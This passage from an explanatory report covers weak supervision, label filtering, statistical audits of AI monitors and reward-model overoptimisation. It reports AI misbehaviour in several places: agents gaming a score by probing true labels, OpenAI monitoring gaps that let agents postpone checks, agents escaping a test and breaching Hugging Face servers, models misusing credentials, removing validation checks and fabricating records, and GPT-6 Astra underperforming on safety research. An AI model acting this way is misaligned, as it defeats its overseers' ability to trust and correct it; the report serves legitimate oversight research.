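Gains were smaller on ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose errors occurred naturally. People checked 500 labels the method had marked as probable errors and found a real problem in 58%. Some labels were plainly wrong, and others were problematic because the photograph showed several objects or the classes overlapped. Removing the suspect images improved accuracy only moderately.

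Northcutt and colleagues also predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews from their text. After 50 passes through a million reviews, a model trained on all the labels was right 84.4% of the time, and one trained on the cleaned set 90.1%. However, they had chosen about a quarter of the training set from reviews that their own methods had already marked as probable errors, which favoured the cleaning. The method also wrongly suggested five stars for one-star reviews that used positive words ironically, because the model ignored word order.

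### Predicting which labels are right

Unlike confident learning, *Trust Functions* uses a set of questions from a related task whose answers the developer knows. The weak supervisor answers these questions, and the researchers record its internal activations at the end of each answer. They train a small network to predict from these activations whether the answer is right. The supervisor then labels new questions, the network scores each label, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

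For general knowledge, the network was trained on MMLU and then scored labels on five other question sets without access to their true answers. About 98% of the labels it kept were correct when the supervisor was Qwen3-0.6B. The figure was 95% for chess puzzles, where the network was trained on the same collection it later filtered, and only 69% for one set of difficult math problems.

The researchers compared students trained on the filtered labels with students trained on the same number of true labels. Each comparison in the table covers one supervisor-student pair.

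| Task | Comparisons | Filtered labels significantly better | No significant difference | True labels significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chess puzzles | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Filtered labels therefore sometimes matched or beat true ones. But the two groups of students had trained on different questions, because the filter selected questions from a large pool. To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the selection, the researchers replaced the supervisor's answers to the selected chess puzzles with the true ones. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each student solved.

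| Student (parameters) | Unfiltered puzzles, true answers | Chosen puzzles, supervisor's answers | Chosen puzzles, true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.0 | 25.4 | 24.8 |
| 4 billion | 36.3 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| 8 billion | 37.0 | 38.0 | 36.2 |
| 14 billion | 39.9 | 44.1 | 43.6 |

For the largest student, 3.7 of the 4.2 points of improvement came from the choice of puzzles. A developer with true labels could make the same choice and get most of the benefit. Every student still did slightly better when trained on the supervisor's answers than on the recorded solutions, which served as the true labels. The two sets of answers differed on fewer than 5% of the chosen puzzles, and on many of these the chess program Stockfish rated the supervisor's move higher, so the recorded solutions were imperfect labels too.

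It is less clear why the students learned more from the chosen puzzles. Those puzzles were easier on average, and the smaller students got part of the gain from training on random puzzles of the same difficulty. The two largest students did slightly worse after training on such puzzles than after training on an ordinary random sample, so ease does not explain their improvement.

Training on filtered labels did not always work nearly as well as training on true labels. When the supervisors and students came from another model family, OLMo2, the largest student solved 41.5% of puzzles after training on filtered labels and 54.5% after training on true ones.

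The researchers also tried a chain, in which each student then supervised a larger one. A 14-billion-parameter model at the end of the chain solved 48.2% of puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest supervisor.

Developers without a fixed training budget have to decide how many labels to keep. With a small clean set from the new task, they can choose the lowest score at which

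share wrong + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

stays below the error rate they will accept. Here n is the number of clean cases above that score, and δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate is higher than the bound. If 4% of 500 such cases are wrong and δ is 0.05, the bound is 9.5%. In one test with a limit of 10%, the researchers kept 16% of the labels, and the error rate stayed within the limit. The guarantee applies to a score fixed in advance, so trying many scores and choosing the best weakens it.

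A trust function needs access to its supervisor's activations, so it cannot filter a human reviewer's verdicts. It also worked poorly when the new task had a different format from the one it had learned on. Removing wrong labels from a blind spot may leave no labels there, in which case the monitor has to work out the right answer from other cases. In the experiments by Shin and colleagues described earlier, students managed this when the missing cases were sums with certain carries, but not when they were runs of symbols that crossed a join.

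### AI agents that search for training methods

Anthropic's study of April 2026 used clean labels to score candidate training methods. Nine copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum. After each attempt, they received a PGR computed from true labels. They reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat task, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. The search took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

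Each of the nine agents started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. When they all started without a suggestion, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR a little under three times the researchers' 0.23.

Wen and colleagues describe several of the successful methods:

- One method (PGR 0.93) searches the student's activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones, and trains mainly on labels that agree with it. It also rewards the student for reversing its answer when the two replies change places.
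- Another (0.75) keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's representation, for example because similar cases have the same label.
- A third (0.68) uses only the supervisor's own confidence. It trains on the half of the labels that the supervisor is most confident about, and then continues on all of them in smaller steps.

A further method (0.78) estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of case and corrects its labels by Bayes's rule. Suppose that the student, before any fine-tuning, gives a probability of 0.8 that reply A is better, and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such cases, the corrected probability of A is

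0.8 × 0.4/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73,

so the student learns to prefer A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability is 0.31 and the student learns to prefer B. The method has no true labels from which to estimate these error rates. It infers them from the student's predictions, so if the student and the supervisor share an error, the method will treat the wrong label as reliable.

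Methods that check the supervisor's labels against the student depend on what the student has already learned, which limits where they work. The agents' best method recovered half as much of the gap on code as on mathematics. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where the student's predictions before training on the labels were much weaker.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without learning from the supervisor. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and watched how the PGR moved, which revealed each true label. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. The remaining entries still benefited from unlimited scoring, because an agent that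 tries many versions and keeps the best partly selects for luck on the test questions. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence than the score of 0.97, although the researchers retuned the methods' settings for those tasks.

Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, described earlier, produced no statistically significant improvement, but it may not have used the method that scored 0.97. According to Anthropic's post, the trial used the agents' most effective method, whereas Wen and colleagues say it used the one based on Bayes's rule, which had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's preferences before fine-tuning, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They had asked the model to choose between A and B immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have produced stronger preferences.

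## How can errors be measured when the labels are the only reference?

The AI agents in Anthropic's study could tell which training methods worked because a program scored every attempt against true labels. A developer without true labels usually checks how often the monitor agrees with the reviewer on new cases, but ranking monitors by this agreement rate can put them in the wrong order.

Suppose a reviewer is right on 85% of yes-or-no cases, a monitor is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. On average, 1,000 cases divide like this:

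| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor right** | 807.5 | 142.5 |
| **Monitor wrong** | 42.5 | 7.5 |

The monitor and the reviewer agree on 815 of the 1,000 cases (81.5%). A monitor that copied the reviewer exactly would agree with her on every case but be right on only 85%. A developer who keeps whichever version agrees most with the labels will therefore choose the copy.

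Even a developer who knows the reviewer's accuracy can learn little about the monitor's accuracy from how often the two agree. If they agree on 81.5% of the 1,000 cases, they disagree on 185. The monitor is right on 96.5% of cases if those 185 include all 150 of the reviewer's mistakes, but on only 66.5% if they include none.

Published evaluations can have this weakness too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports agreement with quality scores for 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. For most of the set, the figures therefore measure agreement with another model, which the paper acknowledges as a real weakness. Repeating the tests usually changed the result by at most one case, but repetition reveals only random errors.

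### Reviewing the disagreements

Developers often ask an expert to settle the cases where the monitor and the reviewer disagree. In the example, the expert sides with the monitor on about 142 of 185 cases and with the reviewer on about 43.

This is enough to decide whether the monitor is more accurate than its labels. On a yes-or-no question, when the monitor and the label agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from the cases where they disagree. Here the difference is (142.5 − 42.5)/1,000, or 10 percentage points, which is the true difference between 95% and 85%.

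The expert reviews only the cases where the monitor and the labels disagree, a procedure that evaluators of medical tests call discrepant analysis. This review does not give the monitor's error rate, because the expert never sees the 7 or 8 cases that both got wrong. A developer who counts every agreed case as correct will put the error rate at 4.25% instead of 5%.

The understatement is small only because the errors were independent. Suppose the reviewer is still wrong on 15% of cases, or 150 in 1,000, but 80 of those mistakes fall in a blind spot that the monitor has learned from her. On the other 920 cases, she makes 70 mistakes and the monitor makes 20, independently of each other.

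| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's true error rate | 5% | 10% |
| Agreement with the reviewer | 81.5% | 91.3% |
| Disagreements per 1,000 cases | 185 | 87 |
| Shared errors per 1,000 cases | 7.5 | 81.5 |
| Monitor's apparent error rate after the review | 4.25% | 1.85% |

The monitor with the blind spot makes twice as many errors, but it agrees more with the reviewer, gives the expert less work and appears more accurate afterwards.

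### Auditing the cases where both agree

To estimate shared errors, the expert also has to review a random sample of the agreed cases. With the shared blind spot, 10,000 cases produce about 870 disagreements and 9,130 agreements. If the expert reviews all the disagreements and 500 of the agreements, about 45 of the 500 will be wrong. That implies about 820 shared errors among all the agreements. Adding the 185 monitor errors found among the disagreements gives an estimated error rate of about 10% for the monitor, which matches its true rate.

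An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If 1% of the passed cases are really violations, a random sample of 300 passed cases will contain no violations 4.9% of the time. A developer who finds no violations in such a sample can therefore say with about 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 1%. When a sample of n cases contains no violations, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

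When violations are rare, a monitor can miss a large share of them even if only 1% of the messages it leaves unflagged are violations. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 messages and is right each time. If 1% of the other 99,000 are violations, it has missed 990, or about half of all violations.

The expert's own errors matter more as the monitor improves. An expert who mistakes 1% of acceptable messages for violations will report about three misses in 300 messages even if the monitor made none. Asking a second expert to check those three removes the false reports but doesn't find the violations that the first expert overlooked. The developer should also hide the earlier verdicts from the expert, who might otherwise defer to them.

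### OpenAI's random sample

OpenAI's post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour and includes a random audit of this kind. Activation probes like those described earlier screen the traffic first. A language model reviews what they flag, and an investigative agent examines whatever that reviewer finds suspicious. For some workloads, the system runs a further automated investigation before alerting a person.

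OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says the company does this because it is still testing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. Traffic from reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model.

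Each miss found in a 5% sample stands for about 20 in the full traffic. If the probes passed a million records and the reviewing model found 10 real cases of misbehaviour in the 50,000 sampled, the developer would estimate 200 in all. The sample is much less reliable for rare behaviour. If a certain kind occurs k times among the passed records, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

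| Occurrences among passed records | Chance that the sample contains one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 59 | 95% |

The sample therefore measures how well the probes work, but it cannot be relied on to stop any particular incident. It also counts only the misses that the reviewing model recognises. If that model recognises half of them, the estimate will be half the true number. A kind of misbehaviour that both the probes and the reviewing model miss will not appear in the estimate, so someone would have to audit the cases that the reviewing model passed against a better standard.

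Random sampling also cannot reveal a problem in records that never enter the system. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have escaped review between May and July. The system had not checked the points at which an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. It also ran its check only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone the check indefinitely by continuing to act. Even a perfect audit of the reviewed traffic would have missed both problems. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

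### Estimating accuracy from three sources

Expert audits are expensive, so statisticians have looked for ways to infer accuracy from agreement alone. This is possible with three sources if their errors are independent.

Suppose half of the cases are violations and the sources have accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃. Sources 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Let c₁₂ be twice their agreement minus 1. Multiplying out gives

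c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1),

and the other two pairs have the same form. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels everything except source 1:

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃.

If the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of cases, so c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so a₁ is 0.9. A developer can find the other two accuracies in the same way, without any true labels.

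Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreements, because the square root can also be negative. The developer therefore has to assume that the sources are right more often than wrong.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979 that handles any number of sources and classes and estimates each source's error rates separately for each class. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as a majority vote, and estimates how often each source errs if that guess is right. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for each case, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

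Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two medical tests can be enough to estimate error rates if doctors use both on two populations with different rates of the disease. Each patient has one of four pairs of results. The shares of the four pairs add up to 1, so each population provides three independent numbers, or six in total. There are also six unknowns: the share of sick people in each population and two error rates for each test. The method requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations, and the two tests to err independently among sick people and among healthy people.

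### What shared errors do to the estimate

A monitor and the reviewer who trained it are unlikely to meet the independence condition, because the monitor may have learned the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the three sources above are a monitor, its reviewer and an outside source. If the monitor's and reviewer's errors were independent, they would both be wrong on the same 2% of cases. The last column shows the estimates if that overlap is 6% instead, with the accuracies unchanged.

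| Source | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Reviewer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Outside source | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The shared errors raise agreement between the monitor and the reviewer from 74% to 82%, and the formula treats the increase as a sign of greater accuracy. The formula also lowers the accuracy estimate for the outside source, even though only that source's errors are independent of the others'.

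If all three sources get the same type of case wrong, the formula overestimates the accuracy of each. Suppose such cases make up 10% of the total, and that on the rest the sources have independent errors and accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their true overall accuracies are then 0.81, 0.72 and 0.63, but the formula gives 0.90, 0.83 and 0.74.

A fourth source allows a partial check of whether the errors are independent. If they are, the products c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ must be equal, so a clear difference between them shows that some sources share errors. Equal products don't prove independence, because four equally accurate sources that fail on the same cases would also pass the test.

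### Two worlds with identical data

No other analysis of the same agreements can solve this problem in general. Li and Cai prove this with the two supervisors described in the previous section, whose scores are the same whether the truth is ½u + v or −½u − v. A student trained on supervisor 1 has a gain of −1 in the first case and 3 in the second. Any procedure without clean labels must get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases. Unlimited unlabelled inputs do not help, and neither does training more students on the supervisors' scores.

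The same limit applies to choosing weights for the supervisors. Without clean labels, any procedure for choosing them leaves the student's expected error at least ¼ above the best achievable error in at least one of the two cases. Equal weights leave it exactly ¼ above in both cases, so no such procedure can guarantee a better result than equal weights.

Each supervisor's score is the true score plus that supervisor's error. Comparing two supervisors' scores reveals only the difference between their errors, so any error they share cancels out. If the true score were higher by some amount and every supervisor's error were lower by the same amount, all the supervisors' scores would stay the same. The three-source formula avoids this problem only by assuming that the sources share no errors beyond those expected by chance.

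A developer who knows how a supervisor was made can sometimes measure a student's gain over it without true labels. Suppose the developer knows that the truth has the form αu + βv and the supervisor is the best fit to the truth using only u. If the supervisor's score is 2u, then α is 2, but β could be anything. A student that is also limited to u will output 2u, so its gain is zero whatever β is. A student whose only feature is the sum u + v will output u + v, and its gain is 2β − 2. This student beats its labels only if β is greater than 1, and the developer cannot know whether it is.

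Li and Cai call this problem leakage. The second student's output contains v, a feature about which the supervisor carries no information. Li and Cai show that developers who know how all the supervisors were trained can calculate every gain from unlabelled data only if no student's output contains such a feature.

### Making a small audit go further

Developers can combine a small audit with the reviewer's verdicts on many other cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Applied to a monitor's accuracy, it starts with agreement on all cases and uses the audit to correct it:

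accuracy = agreement on all cases + average of (right − agrees) over the audited cases.

For each audited case, "right" is 1 if the monitor's verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, and "agrees" is 1 if the verdict matches the reviewer's and 0 otherwise. In the example at the start of this section, agreement is 0.815 and the average correction is 0.135, and they add up to the true accuracy of 0.95. If the audited cases are a random sample and the audit itself is accurate, the estimate is right on average even when the monitor and the reviewer make the same mistakes.

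Adding the reviewer's verdicts can make the estimate less precise than the audit alone. Suppose the developer audits 400 cases and has the reviewer's verdicts on very many others. The audit alone gives an estimate with a standard error (its typical random error) of 1.1 percentage points. Adding the verdicts raises the standard error to 1.8 points, because the reviewer's mistakes make the correction vary more than the monitor's accuracy does.

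A refinement of the method multiplies "agrees" by a weight λ wherever it appears, including in the agreement on all cases. In the example, the best weight is 0.22, which lowers the standard error to 1.0. With the best weight and a very large number of reviewer verdicts, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times that of the audit alone, where ρ is the correlation between "right" and "agrees", so the developer needs a fraction ρ² fewer audits for the same precision. The table shows this saving for a monitor that is right on 95% of cases and makes errors independently of the reviewer.

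| Reviewer's accuracy | Audits saved |
|---|---|
| 85% | 15% |
| 95% | 45% |
| 99% | 82% |

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) found a general limit on this saving. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, using its verdicts can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half. This limit applies when a monitor is more accurate than its labels and those labels are used to judge it.

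When the monitor and the reviewer disagree on a yes-or-no case, exactly one of them is wrong. If the reviewer is no more accurate than the monitor, the monitor is wrong in at most half of their disagreements. This limits ρ² even if every monitor error leads to a disagreement. It can be no higher than (1 − 2e)/(2 − 2e), where e is the monitor's error rate. This limit is always below one half, and it is 0.47 for a monitor with a 5% error rate.

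### Correcting for known error rates

A developer can also use an audit to estimate the reviewer's error rates and then correct her totals. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes this approach with language models as judges, and builds their true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. The simplest correction of this kind uses only arithmetic. If the reviewer flags a share T of violations and a share F of acceptable cases, then

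share of violations = (share flagged − F)/(T − F).

The message reviewer described earlier flags 14.4% of messages. Her blind spot limits T to 0.54, and F is 0.1. The formula gives (0.144 − 0.1)/(0.54 − 0.1), or 10%, which is the true share of violations. If an audit showed only that T was between 0.5 and 0.6 and F between 0.09 and 0.11, the estimate would be between 7% and 13%.

The correction fails when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the type of violation that she always passes doubles from 4% to 8% of messages, replacing acceptable ones. Violations rise to 14% of messages, but the share she flags falls from 14.4% to 14.0%, because there are fewer acceptable messages for her to flag by mistake. With the old error rates, the formula gives a violation rate of 9%, lower than before the change. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* can use separate error rates for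 different regions of the output, which would help a developer who already knew to treat that type of violation separately.

### Planting known errors

Developers can look for blind spots by adding cases they constructed themselves, so that they know the correct answers. For example, they might forge 50 invoices and mix them with real ones. If the monitor catches 40, its detection rate for forgeries of that kind is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%.

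The result applies only to the kinds of error that the developer thought to plant. The message reviewer's monitor catches every violation outside the blind spot, so it would score 100% on planted violations of familiar types, even though it catches only 60% of the violations in real messages.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It also replayed the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, a strengthened version of its monitoring system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI strengthened the system after learning of the incident, so the replay is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Diario TI notes that nobody outside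 the company has published a validation of the system, and that the text of OpenAI's post gives no detection rates.

Planted cases may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes this problem for tests of AI models, which can behave differently when they recognise a test. In one study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. A monitor's detection rate on synthetic transcripts could be similarly misleading if those transcripts make misbehaviour more obvious than real ones do.

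OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors to find failures that its fixed tests do not cover. An auditor changes a task or its environment, watches how the model responds, and then adapts its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI confirms such findings and turns them into fixed tests. It can also use the failures to check whether existing safeguards would have caught them. The findings do not show how common the behaviour is, because the auditors look for the conditions most likely to produce it.

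### Changing one feature at a time

Pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant feature can expose errors even when nobody knows the right answer, because both cases should get the same verdict. If a monitor answers a yes-or-no question differently for the two cases, exactly one of its verdicts is wrong. If this happens in 120 of 1,000 pairs, at least 120 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong, an error rate of at least 6%. The true rate may be higher, since a monitor can also get both cases wrong.

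The test is more informative when the developer knows the correct answer for one version. A developer could take a forged invoice that the monitor flags and change only the currency. If the monitor now passes it, the developer has found a miss and a likely cause. However, the developer has to guess which feature to change. Rewording a message from deep inside a blind spot would not reveal the error, because the monitor would pass both versions.

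Researchers at OpenAI noticed that the company's model GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported nonexistent obstacles when doing safety research. The company's monitors had not flagged this behaviour as misalignment in most of these sessions. To investigate, the researchers gave Astra coding tasks that matched except in their stated purpose. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the finding that Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work.

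A monitor that reads one session at a time is unlikely to find this pattern, because a single incomplete task looks like an ordinary failure. The comparison does not explain why Astra did worse. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. One OpenAI researcher suggested that Astra may treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly, though he said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The researchers also knew which feature to vary only because people had already noticed the problem.

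### Searching for groups with many errors

A developer who has no particular error in mind can group cases by content, audit a few from each group, and look for groups with unusually high error rates. Grouping cases by whether the monitor and the reviewer disagree cannot reveal the kinds of cases that both get wrong in the same way.

Suppose a blind spot makes up 0.1% of cases. A random sample of 1,000 cases has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If a program sorts the cases into 200 groups and the blind spot has a group to itself, auditing five cases from every group also takes 1,000 audits but is certain to find it. If the blind spot makes up only a fifth of the cases in its group, the five audits of that group have a 67% chance of finding it, which is hardly better than random sampling. The method depends on whether the groups separate the cases that the monitor gets wrong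 from the rest.

Another source of evidence, such as users' responses to an AI system, can suggest where to look for errors. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using a reasoning model to find failures from these responses. This can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, because users may object to things the developers never thought to test. It is less likely to reveal mistakes that users do not notice, such as a false answer that they believe.

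The more groups a developer examines, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what language models overlook when they act as judges, compared results across 22 groups without correcting for the number of comparisons. If 22 groups are equally good and a developer tests each one with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 68%, assuming the tests are independent. The developer can guard against this by searching for suspicious groups in one half of the audited cases and checking them in the other half.

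The study also shows how a measurement error can look like a blind spot. It used a small language model to decide whether a judge's complaint referred to the marked part of a text, and no person audited these decisions. If the model failed to match a correct complaint to the marked part, the judge would appear to have missed a problem it had found. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* therefore gives more weight to results that do not depend on the matching model.

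## What happens when a monitor's verdicts select or train another system?

An audit estimates a monitor's error rate on the kinds of cases the audit sampled. That rate no longer applies once developers use the monitor's scores to choose which outputs to keep, or to train the model that writes them, because both uses favour outputs that the monitor scores too highly.

The simplest case is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n candidate answers to a question and the developer keeps the one the monitor scores highest. Suppose the monitor scores 99% of candidates perfectly, but the other 1% are bad answers that it scores above all the rest. This monitor is far more accurate than a reviewer who errs on 10% of answers. But the developer will keep a bad answer whenever the n candidates include at least one of these bad answers, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% of the time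 with 100 candidates.

The table also shows the average true quality of the chosen answer, assuming that bad answers have a quality of −3 and the quality of the rest follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Candidates | Chance of choosing a bad answer | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | −3.00 |

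Selecting from more candidates improves results up to about 11 candidates and worsens them beyond that. The monitor's error rate across all candidates is 1% in every row.

Ordinary noise in the scores would not cause this decline. If each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error of equal variance, the best-scoring of 100 candidates has an average score of about 3.5 and an average quality of about 1.8, or half its score. Choosing from more candidates would still produce better answers. The decline in the table occurs because the monitor's errors are concentrated among its highest scores, which an average error rate does not show.

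Training a model on the monitor's scores also exploits systematic errors more than random ones. If a reviewer occasionally rewards a bad answer by accident, the model learns little from her mistakes because they favour no particular behaviour. But if a monitor consistently rewards one kind of bad answer, the model learns to produce it. Training a monitor to imitate imperfect labels removes their random errors but can leave the systematic ones, so the monitor may be more accurate than its labels on average and still be easy to exploit.

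*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n selection to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, the average true score rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as n grows. Its method for finding the best n needs true scores for a sample of outputs, which is another use for clean labels.

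### The true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the standard experiment on this problem, designed to measure how far a developer can safely optimise against a reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It compared pairs of answers, and its choices served as training labels for smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each small model and tracked how the gold model scored those answers.

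They used both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, even though the small model's own score kept rising. Let K be the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the language model's original ones, and let d be √K. For best-of-n, K is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score's change from its starting level closely followed

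- best-of-n: d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α measures the initial benefit and β how quickly it wears off, and both depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n formula peaks at d = 2, or about 147 candidates, and returns to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

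Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any in that data.

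The gold model both supplied the labels and defined the truth, so the labels in this experiment had no errors. A monitor can therefore fail under optimisation even when its training labels are perfect. Gao and colleagues note that real labellers add another source of failure, which their experiment does not capture, because their labels can differ from what people actually want.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

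Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 candidates per question.

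This peak grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%, and a thousandfold increase from there would add 24%.

The formula comes from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest. If a share p of answers is relevant to a given question, the labels can help a developer choose among about 2pM of them. The best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average, which leads to the bound

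gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

When the divergence K is small, it limits the gain. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of labels, further optimisation cannot raise the bound on the gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of labels.

In the experiments, all the test questions were new, so the reward models had to generalise to answers that no comparison had covered. The √log M formula fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest reward models, growth in proportion to log M fitted about as well.

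Aouad and colleagues also trained on noisy labels. They added randomness to the gold model's choices, making mistakes more likely when two answers were close in quality, and this changed 33.6% of the labels. The same trend held, with a slightly looser fit. This agrees with the earlier evidence that training can average out random errors. The experiment did not include systematic errors, human labels or reinforcement learning.

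### Better test scores, weaker resistance

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested whether a more accurate monitor also provides a better training signal. Its monitors, called verifiers, decide whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem matches the known correct answer. Rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of correct ones, often because the format was unusual. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected.

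They fine-tuned one such model to judge answers and gave it a better prompt. On answers that the rules had not accepted, the share of its approvals that were right rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used verifiers to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Its best average score on mathematics tests was 55.0 with the rules alone, 57.3 with the original language model as a second check, and 55.6 with the fine-tuned one.

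Verifiers fine-tuned on labelled examples were more accurate in tests than the general-purpose models but often easier to exploit. During training, an exploited verifier came to give higher rewards than GPT-4o would have given the same answers. Huang and colleagues later found that empty characters or garbled text could fool every verifier that wrote out its reasoning before deciding. Verifiers that gave a verdict directly were much more resistant. Ordinary test answers rarely contain such text, so measuring a verifier's accuracy on them reveals little about how it responds to empty characters or garbled text.

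### Cheap verifiers and capable students

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, AltSlate Labs, August 2026) examines cascades, a common way to save money. In a cascade, a cheap model (the student) answers every question and a verifier checks the answers. If the verifier accepts an answer, the user receives it. If not, a teacher, usually a stronger model, writes a replacement.

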